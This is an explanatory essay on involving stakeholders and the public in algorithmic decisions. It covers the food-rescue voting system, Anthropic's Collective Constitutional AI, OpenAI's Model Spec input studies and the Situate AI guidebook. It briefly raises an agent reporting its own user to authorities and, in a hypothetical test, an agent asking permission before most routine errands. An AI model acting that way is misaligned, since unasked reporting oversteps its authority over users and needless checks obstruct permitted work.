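All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last. Participants reasoned that the staff ran the service and knew most about it, while donors had little to do with the food once it left the building.

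The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each employee had about 15 votes and each person from a recipient organisation had three. These weights can change the result. If the dispatcher, manager and volunteer in the example have 46, 24 and 19 votes, the shelter gets 111 points and the youth club 108, so the bread goes to the shelter.

Participants set these weights themselves, which is more than most consultations allow. But the final rule gave the charity's staff almost half the votes, even though the charity wanted the software partly to correct its dispatchers' habits. Clients had no votes and no say in how the participants divided them.

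### Which model represents a person

Ten of the 15 participants who compared their two models chose the one trained on paired choices, and five chose their handwritten rule. Lee and colleagues tested both models on 50 new pairs. Across the 14 people with results, the trained models predicted an average of 83 per cent of choices and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. However, the test also used paired choices, so it favoured the model trained on them. For one volunteer, though, the trained model predicted only 56 per cent of her answers, little better than chance, while her handwritten rule predicted 80 per cent.

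The two methods sometimes brought out different opinions. Comparing pairs made one employee think about daily operations, so her trained model emphasised travel time. When she wrote a rule, she favoured recipients in areas with low incomes and high poverty. She eventually chose the trained model because it was more practical, although she liked her handwritten rule as a way to push herself. A manager at a recipient organisation chose his own rule, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and his trained model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case reactions.

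If the researchers had used only one method, they would have recorded only one of these opinions. Letting people compare both and choose is probably the best feature of the framework, but it takes hours of each person's time. The eight who left early never had the choice, and the final rule used their trained models.

Building the models also corrected some of the staff's assumptions. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. They had expected volunteers to care mainly about travel time, but the volunteers' models varied widely. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," one employee said. The charity could have acted on these findings without using any software.

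### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues applied the finished rule to 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018 and compared the rule's choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' rule |
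|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule spread donations much more evenly, sent somewhat more of them to poorer areas, and shortened the typical journey by about a tenth. Greater fairness did not reduce efficiency here because the dispatchers, relying on memory under pressure, had not been especially efficient, whereas a computer could check every recipient.

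The comparison probably makes the software look better than it is. It excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that kind of food, but real dispatchers also have to deal with organisations that refuse a donation or do not answer the phone. Some of the dispatchers' apparent favouritism may have reflected which organisations accepted donations.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, a more even distribution than under the stakeholders' rule, so almost any method that did not depend on memory would have spread the donations more widely. Random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, but a rule written by the three employees, or by the researchers alone, might have. The study did not test such a rule, so it provides very little evidence on whether a rule built by stakeholders works better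 than one built without them, though it provides good evidence that one can work.

### Advice or action

The finished ranking could be used at any degree of delegation. The software could show it to a dispatcher, prepare a delivery for approval, or send the food to the first organisation on the list without anyone's approval. The vote among participants' models covered who should receive each donation but not who should make the final decision.

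The researchers designed the software to advise a dispatcher. Its screen shows the top twelve recipients, with each one's Borda score and average ranking by each stakeholder group. When participants tried it, almost all were glad that a dispatcher would decide, although two acknowledged that full automation might be more efficient. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know that someone at a particular organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies.

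The historical results, however, come from a simulation in which the software made every choice, whereas the participants wanted it to advise dispatchers. A dispatcher who picked the most familiar name from each list of twelve could recreate some of the old inequality. One who always accepted the first name would come close to the simulated results but would add no local knowledge. To find out which happens, the charity would have to record how often dispatchers reject the first recommendation and who benefits when they do.

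At the welfare office, former applicants, caseworkers and residents could each train a model on pairs of applications, and the models' votes would rank all 5,000. The ranking would not settle whether a caseworker must read a file before the office opens an investigation, or whether to investigate 500 people or 300, so the city would have to ask participants those questions separately.

### What the charity uses now

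Lee and colleagues planned to deploy their system next. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now have software that ranks recipients, but it seems to use a different, simpler rule. Food Rescue Hero provides the platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. Its *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a tool called Suggested Nonprofits and traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn. The tool became widely available in 2024, according to Food Rescue Hero's *2024* (2024).

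Suggested Nonprofits removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or have not received a donation recently. Food Rescue Hero's description mentions no models of individual stakeholders and no voting. The tool leaves out local figures on food insecurity because they do not cover all the areas where the platform operates.

In the original project, the charity's staff put the most weight on travel time and the date of the last donation. Donors, recipients and volunteers gave these about as much weight as poverty, income and access to food. A list based on distance and time since the last donation is therefore closer to the staff's priorities than to those of the other groups. Food Rescue Hero attributes the choice of factors to missing data, and there is no sign that it meant to overrule anyone. But the participants were only advisers,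 so the operator could drop their priorities without consulting them again.

The simpler list may still have helped. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, gives no figures for other sites. Some of the increase could have happened without the tool, because organisations often recover after an unusually quiet period and total deliveries may have grown. If the improvement is real, it suggests that much of the benefit came from reminding busy dispatchers about neglected organisations, which does not require an elaborate vote.

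### Options that leave out what people want

A paired choice asks people to pick A or B, even if they want neither. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using the example of San Francisco's school assignment system, which began in 2011. Parents ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm tried to assign each child to a school high on their parents' list. The district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse and access to good schools fairer. By 2018 it had voted to redesign the system, largely because families' rankings differed by race and income.

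Robertson and Salehi found that parents with more time could visit more schools, and that many relied on friends' opinions about which schools were best. Parents without a car could not realistically choose a distant school with no bus. A council representing African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but families could not ask for these by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated, so the algorithm could satisfy preferences without doing what the district wanted.

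WeBuildAI avoids part of this problem. The food charity's participants said what they thought would do the most good, whereas parents in San Francisco were choosing for their own children. The charity's participants also influenced the general rule, as Robertson and Salehi recommend, instead of only ranking its possible results. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can be useful if stakeholders have fairly equal power, and cite the food project in support.

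However, power was not very equal in Pittsburgh. Recipient organisations depended on the charity for food, and their clients did not take part. Participants could decide which organisation got a carload of bread, but the paired choices gave them no way to ask for more fresh food, paid drivers or a pantry in a district that had none. A charity could reduce the problem by asking participants what was missing before settling on the features, and by adding a "neither, because…" option to each pair. This would at least produce a list of requests that the algorithm could not meet.

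Robertson and Salehi also describe a simpler use of technology. In 2014 a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, showed San Francisco officials simulations of a proposal to give local children higher priority than children from underserved neighbourhoods. In the simulations, the change made access to good schools less fair, and officials rejected it. Participants building a rule could benefit from the same kind of evidence. Someone who gives closeness a weight of 3 may reconsider after seeing which organisations would go without.

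### Answers that change from day to day

Fitting a model to someone's choices makes sense only if the person would choose much the same way next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of the two experiments recruited 82 people, of whom 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

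When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individual participants gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. On three harder pairs, they gave their own most common answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time, but someone answering at random would score at least 50 per cent on this measure. The published averages and spread for one of these harder pairs imply that a participant asked twice would give different answers about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

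Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their estimated scores for the two patients were close. The random utility model predicts this pattern, so people can be somewhat inconsistent and still have stable weights. The volunteer in the bakery example, who has a 58 per cent chance of choosing the youth club, would often change her answer even though her values stayed the same.

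Another problem is that people's weights are hard to learn from a small number of choices. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. But when the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, the models from different sessions agreed on only 89 per cent. Much of the apparent instability therefore came from trying to learn someone's weights from 60 answers, and participants in the food project started with only 40 to 50.

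One remedy is to combine many people's choices so that their errors partly cancel. Procaccia's lecture describes a mathematical result in favour of the Borda rule, which is that noisy predictions are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far enough apart. This protection is weaker if a few people hold most of the votes, since an error in one employee's model counts as much as the same error in five recipients' models.

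Pooling everyone's answers into one model is riskier than giving each voter a separate model, as WeBuildAI does. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises earlier work for estimating one set of scores from all respondents, although their preferences varied greatly. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used kidney choices collected over two weeks, found that models of individuals outperformed group models and models based on stable preferences. These results support using separate models, but they do not show that a model that predicts someone's answers has captured what the person would want after more thought.

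How much the remaining errors matter depends on the decision. If the software misjudges a near-tie between two food pantries, the loser can have the next donation, but a patient wrongly passed over for a kidney may die waiting. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking each question once may be enough if preferences are clear or the stakes are low, but that policies on matters such as transplants should not rest on studies that never repeat a question.

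### Reasoning that weights cannot capture

A weighted sum also gives equal weight to each additional unit of a feature. If having one child raises a patient's score by half a point, having two must raise it by a full point. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and found that many did not think this way.

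One participant gave priority to a patient with children but refused to distinguish between one child and two, because the patient's death would cause enormous suffering either way. Some thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when they believed a patient's risk of dying became serious. Others counted only young dependents. Several compared patients on one feature and turned to the next only if the patients were close on the first. Half the participants used thresholds or other patterns that a simple weighted sum cannot represent, and four changed their minds about a feature during the interview.

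Some people in the food project preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones. More flexible models can represent such preferences, but they need more data. Lee and colleagues tried models that allowed for this pattern, which matched the shape of people's preferences better but predicted their choices slightly less well. Neural networks and decision trees did no better. Each person had given so few answers that the extra flexibility mostly led the models to fit noise in the data.

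Handwritten rules partly solve the problem, because people can state a threshold directly, such as ten points for having any children and nothing more for a second. Keswani and colleagues warn that covering every situation might require an unmanageable number of rules, and that each person would need different ones. Their participants could usually say which features mattered more, but not by how much. The method also requires a short list of features. No such list exists for a chatbot's possible answers, which is one reason developers seeking public input on language models have asked for written principles instead.

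A deeper disagreement is whether a model has to reason as people do. Keswani and colleagues argue that matching people's decisions is not enough, because people may distrust a system that reaches the same answer by a different route. One participant worried that AI does not "have my thought process". But a weighted sum is easy to inspect, so people can object if it gives too much weight to distance. A model that imitated all their thresholds and exceptions might be harder to check. A simple rule that people can correct is probably the better choice for routine food deliveries. In kidney allocation, the unusual cases that such a rule gets wrong may matter most, and 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI to be used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

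### Models as a starting point for discussion

WeBuildAI combines people's opinions without requiring them to persuade one another. In *Deliberating with AI* (2023), by contrast, Zhang and colleagues, including Min Kyung Lee, had professors and students use a web tool to build and evaluate models from a university's past graduate admissions decisions. The groups then used the models to discuss where those decisions had gone wrong and how to make better ones. The aim was to improve the judgement of the people who choose students, so the university did not have to delegate any decisions to the software.

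Discussion gives participants more room to object than paired choices do. A student can say that the records leave out something important, or that a measure of achievement really reflects which applicants could afford help. In a paired comparison, she could only choose between the two applicants. A group can also ask why two models differ, whereas the Borda rule combines their rankings regardless of why they differ.

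However, a student in a discussion may hesitate to contradict a professor whose reference she will need, but a vote counts her model even if she says nothing. Discussion also does not solve the problem of absent stakeholders. Students at a university know what it is like to apply there, but rejected applicants may have different complaints. To combine the two methods, people could discuss which features to include, build their models privately, and meet again to look at the results before voting. Lee and colleagues suggest adding public discussion where opinions are polarised. In the welfare office, caseworkers and former applicants could first argue about whether to use neighbourhood data at all. No set of weights would settle that question if the city had already put the data on the list.

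## Public input into the rules language models follow

Some developers of language models write rules in ordinary language for how a model should behave, then train it to follow them. Members of the public can read and criticise these rules and propose their own, whereas the food charity's participants weighted a list of features. Researchers can then trace a participant's written suggestion to a rule, and the rule to measured changes in the model's behaviour.

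Many of these rules concern delegation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which apply until a user or a business building on the model asks for something else. For example, a hard rule requires the model to refuse to help make a bomb, while a default keeps it polite unless a user asks it to be rude. For agents, the Spec lists considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, that the model must balance against finishing quickly. Changing one sentence in such a document can change how often an agent asks all its users for permission.

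### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

The first full experiment took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. During training, a model chooses which of several possible responses better fits a principle, and those choices help train the final model. In an older method, paid workers pick the response they prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on legal theory, argues that the public can more easily understand and debate written principles than the workers' opaque choices.

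Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe six steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used Polis, a website that collects opinions from large groups. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
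3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. They kept the statements with the most support across opinion groups, stopping at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95.
5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
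6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model followed the participants' principles, and the Standard model followed those that Anthropic used for Claude.

The filter in the first step may have excluded many people. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and the others would still come across chatbots at their banks and welfare offices.

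In the third step, the researchers also discarded the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. The statement would matter more today because an agent with access to email can report its own user, and whether it should be allowed to is now a serious question about delegation.

For the fourth step, Polis sorted participants by how they voted into two groups, with about two-thirds of them in the larger one. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

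group-aware consensus = P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 45 per cent of the smaller group support a statement. About 77 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43. The lowest score among the statements in the constitution was 0.723. Even if everyone in the larger group had agreed, a statement would have needed the support of at least 72 per cent of the smaller group.

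*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by preventing the larger group from imposing its views on the smaller one, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If wheelchair users made up 3 per cent of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, and easily qualify. The participants did approve a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, but the method did not guarantee that they would.

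Most statements were not very divisive. On the median statement, agreement exceeded disagreement by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could therefore transcend partisan divides. But people who agree that AI should be respectful and truthful can still disagree about what it should do when the truth is hurtful. Participants did not say which principles should prevail in a conflict, and the researchers gave no extra weight to the principles people cared about most, which left the trade-offs to the model.

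### How the public's principles changed the model

The participants' constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The participants' version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It also more often described what a model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what a model should avoid.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
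| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Resemblance to the opinions of US political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from paid raters who talked to two models at once and chose the better response. The scores use the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. The paper describes the models as equivalent on harmlessness, although the Standard model's small lead was narrowly statistically significant.

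The bias test uses questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes to answer them. The Public model improved most on disability, which fits the participants' principle on that subject. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. They also could not isolate the effect of any single principle.

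The political test compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The Public model did not shift left or right, but it resembled every group slightly less. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. Since the participants had asked for impartiality, a model that resembles them less may be behaving more as they wanted, because people with strong political views may not want a chatbot to share them.

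The public's principles also seem to have affected when the model refused. The Standard model declined to say whether the moon landing was faked or to discuss legalising murder, while the Public model explained the evidence that the landing was real and argued against legalising murder. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary conversations. They also noticed that the Public model could be less polite on controversial subjects, even though its constitution included a principle about being friendly.

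Huang and colleagues wanted the model to behave as the public preferred, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it did. The request test would require a score for each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow specific principles. The outcome test would have required the participants to judge the model, but the raters were other people, recruited through a company that supplies workers for AI projects. They compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness rather than against the participants' wishes. Sending participants some unlabelled pairs of responses from the two models would have shown, fairly cheaply, which model they preferred.

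The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It produced research models of the same size and design as Claude Instant 1.2, a 2023 product. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for those models. The constitution published in January 2026 was developed differently, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page document that explains the reasons for Claude's values. Holding a vote on a document like this would be much harder than asking a thousand people to vote on 275 short statements, which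 they can do in an afternoon.

### Public judgments and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team after funding outside experiments in democratic input. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The team published its first detailed results in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

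Unlike Anthropic's participants, who had proposed general rules, OpenAI's judged examples. They reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Huang and colleagues had suggested showing participants examples of model behaviour because examples make it easier to see what a rule means in practice.

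OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure compares people's preferences with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not with how ChatGPT behaves. It may also be too high, because the ranking model had already been trained partly on human preference data and could have interpreted vague rules in whatever way people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and suggests repeating the comparison with other models. The figure also depends on the prompts OpenAI chose, since a set with more questions about sex and politics would probably have produced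 less agreement.

OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Reading every response by hand would be impractical with many more participants. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it could not check whether it had understood them.

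OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists one of the changes OpenAI adopted and two requests it did not adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives a similar account.

| Subject | Decision | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted: the Spec now allows it whatever the party, politician or topic, unless it is manipulative in certain ways | A clarification of the existing rule |
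| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and safeguards needed |

None of these decisions reversed a position OpenAI already held. The Spec had already permitted general persuasive political content, and the new wording clarified the scope of that permission. OpenAI has kept its restrictions on tailored messages. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

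The decision on erotica came closer to what participants wanted. In October 2025, two months after the survey results, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive defended the decision against criticism. But OwnYourAI notes that the company already intended to take the position participants favored, so the survey may have made no difference.

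OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting or postponing popular requests and published the participants' responses. Outsiders can therefore apply at least part of the request test, which they cannot do for the RSA's jury or the Industry-Wide Forum.

### Criteria written by the participants

In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), that used the participants' criteria as well as their rankings. The researchers assembled about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and no suggestion that poor people are lazy. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

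In a test of whether people preferred responses that met more of the criteria, 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75 per cent of pairs.

Disagreement between people probably explains much of the difference. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one response, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice will be wrong for the other 40. A developer could match the average preference closely and still give a large minority answers they dislike.

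Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Its criteria can also be in tension with one another. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". Under the four criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would probably regard that affirmation as an opinion.

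All five models the researchers scored from the GPT-5 family got above 50 per cent. Versions that reason before answering did better than ordinary chat versions, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests did worst. The scores measure how well the models' responses met the criteria, not what the public thinks of the models. The 297 new participants bring the study closer to the population test, but they ranked responses the researchers had prepared rather than judging their own experience of using ChatGPT.

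OpenAI does not always treat a higher score as better, and the follow-up reports no further changes to the Model Spec. Changes to the Spec may not reach users immediately. In March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the models it offers do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind new rules, accidentally teach the opposite behaviour or fail to cover unusual situations. The company now publishes tests that compare its models with the Spec, but these measure compliance with OpenAI's rules, including those on which the public disagreed.

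### Whether agents ask when people want them to

Participants in these studies judged what a chatbot should write, which is only part of what an agent does. OpenAI drew its prompts from twelve principles in the Model Spec. One was "Avoid overstepping", but none was specifically about limiting the side effects of an agent's actions. Someone's preference for a polite answer about a bank transfer, for example, does not show whether they want the model to ask before making the transfer.

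The Collective Intelligence Project has announced a plan, called the Representative Agent Evaluation Framework, to test whether AI agents behave as individuals and groups prefer. The tests would use the Global Dialogues surveys, in which most people wanted agents to ask first in high-stakes situations. They would cover the balance between permission and speed, and between human oversight and automation. The announcement gives no results.

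Such a test would have to count unnecessary questions as well as missing ones. Suppose testers give an agent 100 errands in a simulated inbox and bank account, and 20 of the errands involve a payment. The agent asks before 19 of the payments, but also before 60 of the other 80 errands. Its users might soon start approving everything without reading it. The survey supports asking about payments, but it does not show how many interruptions people would accept for routine errands.

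Testers would also need to decide whose preference counts. Even if most people want an agent to ask before paying, some may find being asked irritating. A developer could make asking the default and let each user change it. The test should then check that the default suits most people and that the agent obeys users who change it.

### Why developers keep the final decision

OpenAI gives several reasons for not simply adopting what participants prefer. Its reviewers consider risks that do not appear in the example conversations, such as whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. They also consider whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends, and whether a change fits the company's safety policy and products. Participants ranked the responses to each prompt without weighing trade-offs between principles. For example, someone could support erotica for adults without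 considering how to keep it from children or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

These are good reasons not to turn survey answers directly into rules, but weaker reasons for the company to decide alone. OpenAI could give participants its evidence about political targeting, let them question experts, and then survey them again, as in a deliberative poll. If most still wanted tailored content, the company would at least know that the disagreement did not come from missing information.

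Letting users change the defaults settles some disagreements without a collective decision, since one person can have a blunt assistant and another a gentle one. But this does not help people affected by someone else's use of the system. A voter who receives a tailored political message cannot change the settings of the assistant the campaign used to write it, so somebody has to make a rule for both of them.

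*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that under Claude's constitution "Anthropic decides", and argues that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. OpenAI argues that publishing detailed rules helps debate, because readers can tell whether a behaviour they dislike is intended or a mistake. Both could be right, since people can criticise a published rule more precisely but still have no power to change it. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, argues that voluntary experiments by companies are not enough and calls for policymakers to create institutions for public deliberation.

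Participation may have more influence on systems that other organisations build from these models. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that communities cannot realistically overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models, but can help adapt them to particular uses. A city could ask former welfare applicants to help write its assistant's instructions, including when it must pass a question to a caseworker, and then show them how the assistant behaves. The applicants could also tell the city that they did not want an assistant. Anthropic's participants had less room to reject the chatbot itself, because their invitation read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

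## Deciding before a system is built whether to use one

A city that wants to know whether people would accept a system at all should ask them before anyone builds it. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) call a decision not to build a proposed system non-development, and a decision to stop building or using one abandonment. Abandonment after launch can come too late for many of the people affected. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before it realised that the system had falsely flagged over 90 per cent of its cases, as Kawakami, Coston and colleagues report in *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024).

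### Why later participation rarely reopens the decision

By the time an agency consults the public about a system, its staff have often invested heavily in the idea and are reluctant to explore alternatives. They have also decided what problem to solve. If a welfare office has decided that its problem is unlawful claims, residents can ask it to remove a variable from the model or require a caseworker's approval, but no change to the model will make the application form easier to fill in. A community advocate who worked with Kawakami's group described agencies postponing engagement until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created".

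Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the way agencies record participation favors requests to change a system over objections to building it. A request to drop a variable fits into attendance counts, coded comments and compliance reports because it gives someone a task to complete, but "don't build this" has no obvious place in them. They call this the legibility trap, and argue that a legal duty to consult does not avoid it, because agencies still have to document the consultation. Their evidence is a close reading of 22 documents on three American cases: a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit, and Oakland's law on approving surveillance technology. These documents show what officials wrote down, but not whether better records would have changed their decisions.

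Objections of principle may also carry less weight than practical ones. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic, industry and press sources and identified six kinds of reason for dropping a system: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources and legal concerns. In the real cases they collected, the reasons often had little to do with ethics. Residents who oppose a system may therefore have a better chance of stopping it if they show that it will not work than if they argue that it is wrong.

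Successful early objections are hard to study, however, because organisations seldom publish anything about systems they never built. A consultation that stops a proposal early therefore leaves less evidence than one that fails to stop a finished product.

### A guidebook for the first meeting

The Situate AI Guidebook is a set of questions and a meeting procedure for public agencies deciding whether to develop or adopt a proposed AI tool. Most earlier toolkits are written for agencies that have already decided to go ahead. Kawakami and colleagues designed the guidebook between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Four of the 19 American human services agencies they approached took part, and these four may have been unusually willing to have their decisions questioned.

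Participants first suggested their own questions, so that other people's ideas would not influence them, and then commented on the questions collected so far. The final list has 132 questions in four groups.

| Group | Number of questions | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | How might frontline workers respond to the tool? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can we agree on what fairness means here? |
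| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the definition of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who will monitor the tool, and what would the ideal team look like? |

An agency would use the guidebook in four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses one or more groups of questions and invites people who can help answer them. Data questions may need only technical staff, while social and legal questions call for a wider range of people.
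2. The group discusses a recommended selection, such as 19 of the 52 questions on goals, and can add or substitute others. The facilitator notes disagreements and missing information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counter-arguments. The group meets again as people complete the tasks.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments at public meetings and online, and announces how it will address people's concerns.

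The group does not have to reach a consensus. The researchers originally required one, but participants called this impractical and unnecessary. A report can therefore recommend going ahead and still include a caseworker's objection. One frontline worker warned that many social workers avoid confrontation, and suggested that they meet separately first and bring their concerns to the joint meeting in writing. The same worker wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy staff might otherwise skip the meetings and leave them to an unrepresentative few.

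Although advocates helped write the questions, the current version of the guidebook is meant for an agency's own staff. Community members might attend some discussions, but Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that the guidebook is not yet designed to support conversations between staff and outsiders. Most applicants would first hear of a proposal in the fourth stage, after staff had defined the problem and recommended an answer. That is earlier than in most consultations, but the advocate's complaint about late feedback would still partly apply.

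The four agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. On the project's website, Kawakami and colleagues still label version 1 a work in progress and list no trials. Nobody has yet shown whether agencies that use it reject more bad proposals.

### Three questions about a benefits proposal

Staff in the hypothetical welfare office could use the guidebook to discuss the proposed software, which would choose 500 of 5,000 applications to investigate.

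**What evidence suggests that the problem exists and that technology could solve it?** The office knows that 300 of its 500 investigations were needless. It does not know how many unlawful claims it missed among the other 4,500 applications, because nobody investigated them. Suppose it checks 200 of these at random and finds four unlawful claims. That suggests about 90 missed claims in total, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 25 to 225. Staff also review the 300 needless investigations and find that 150 began with a missing document. Phone calls might have prevented those 150 without any new software.

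**If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems would it create elsewhere?** Suppose developers train the software to find applications that contain errors, and 1,200 of the 5,000 do, mostly through honest mistakes. A perfect tool would send all 1,200 to investigators who have time for only 500. A developer in the guidebook study faced a similar problem when managers asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected it. The developer realised that the model would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

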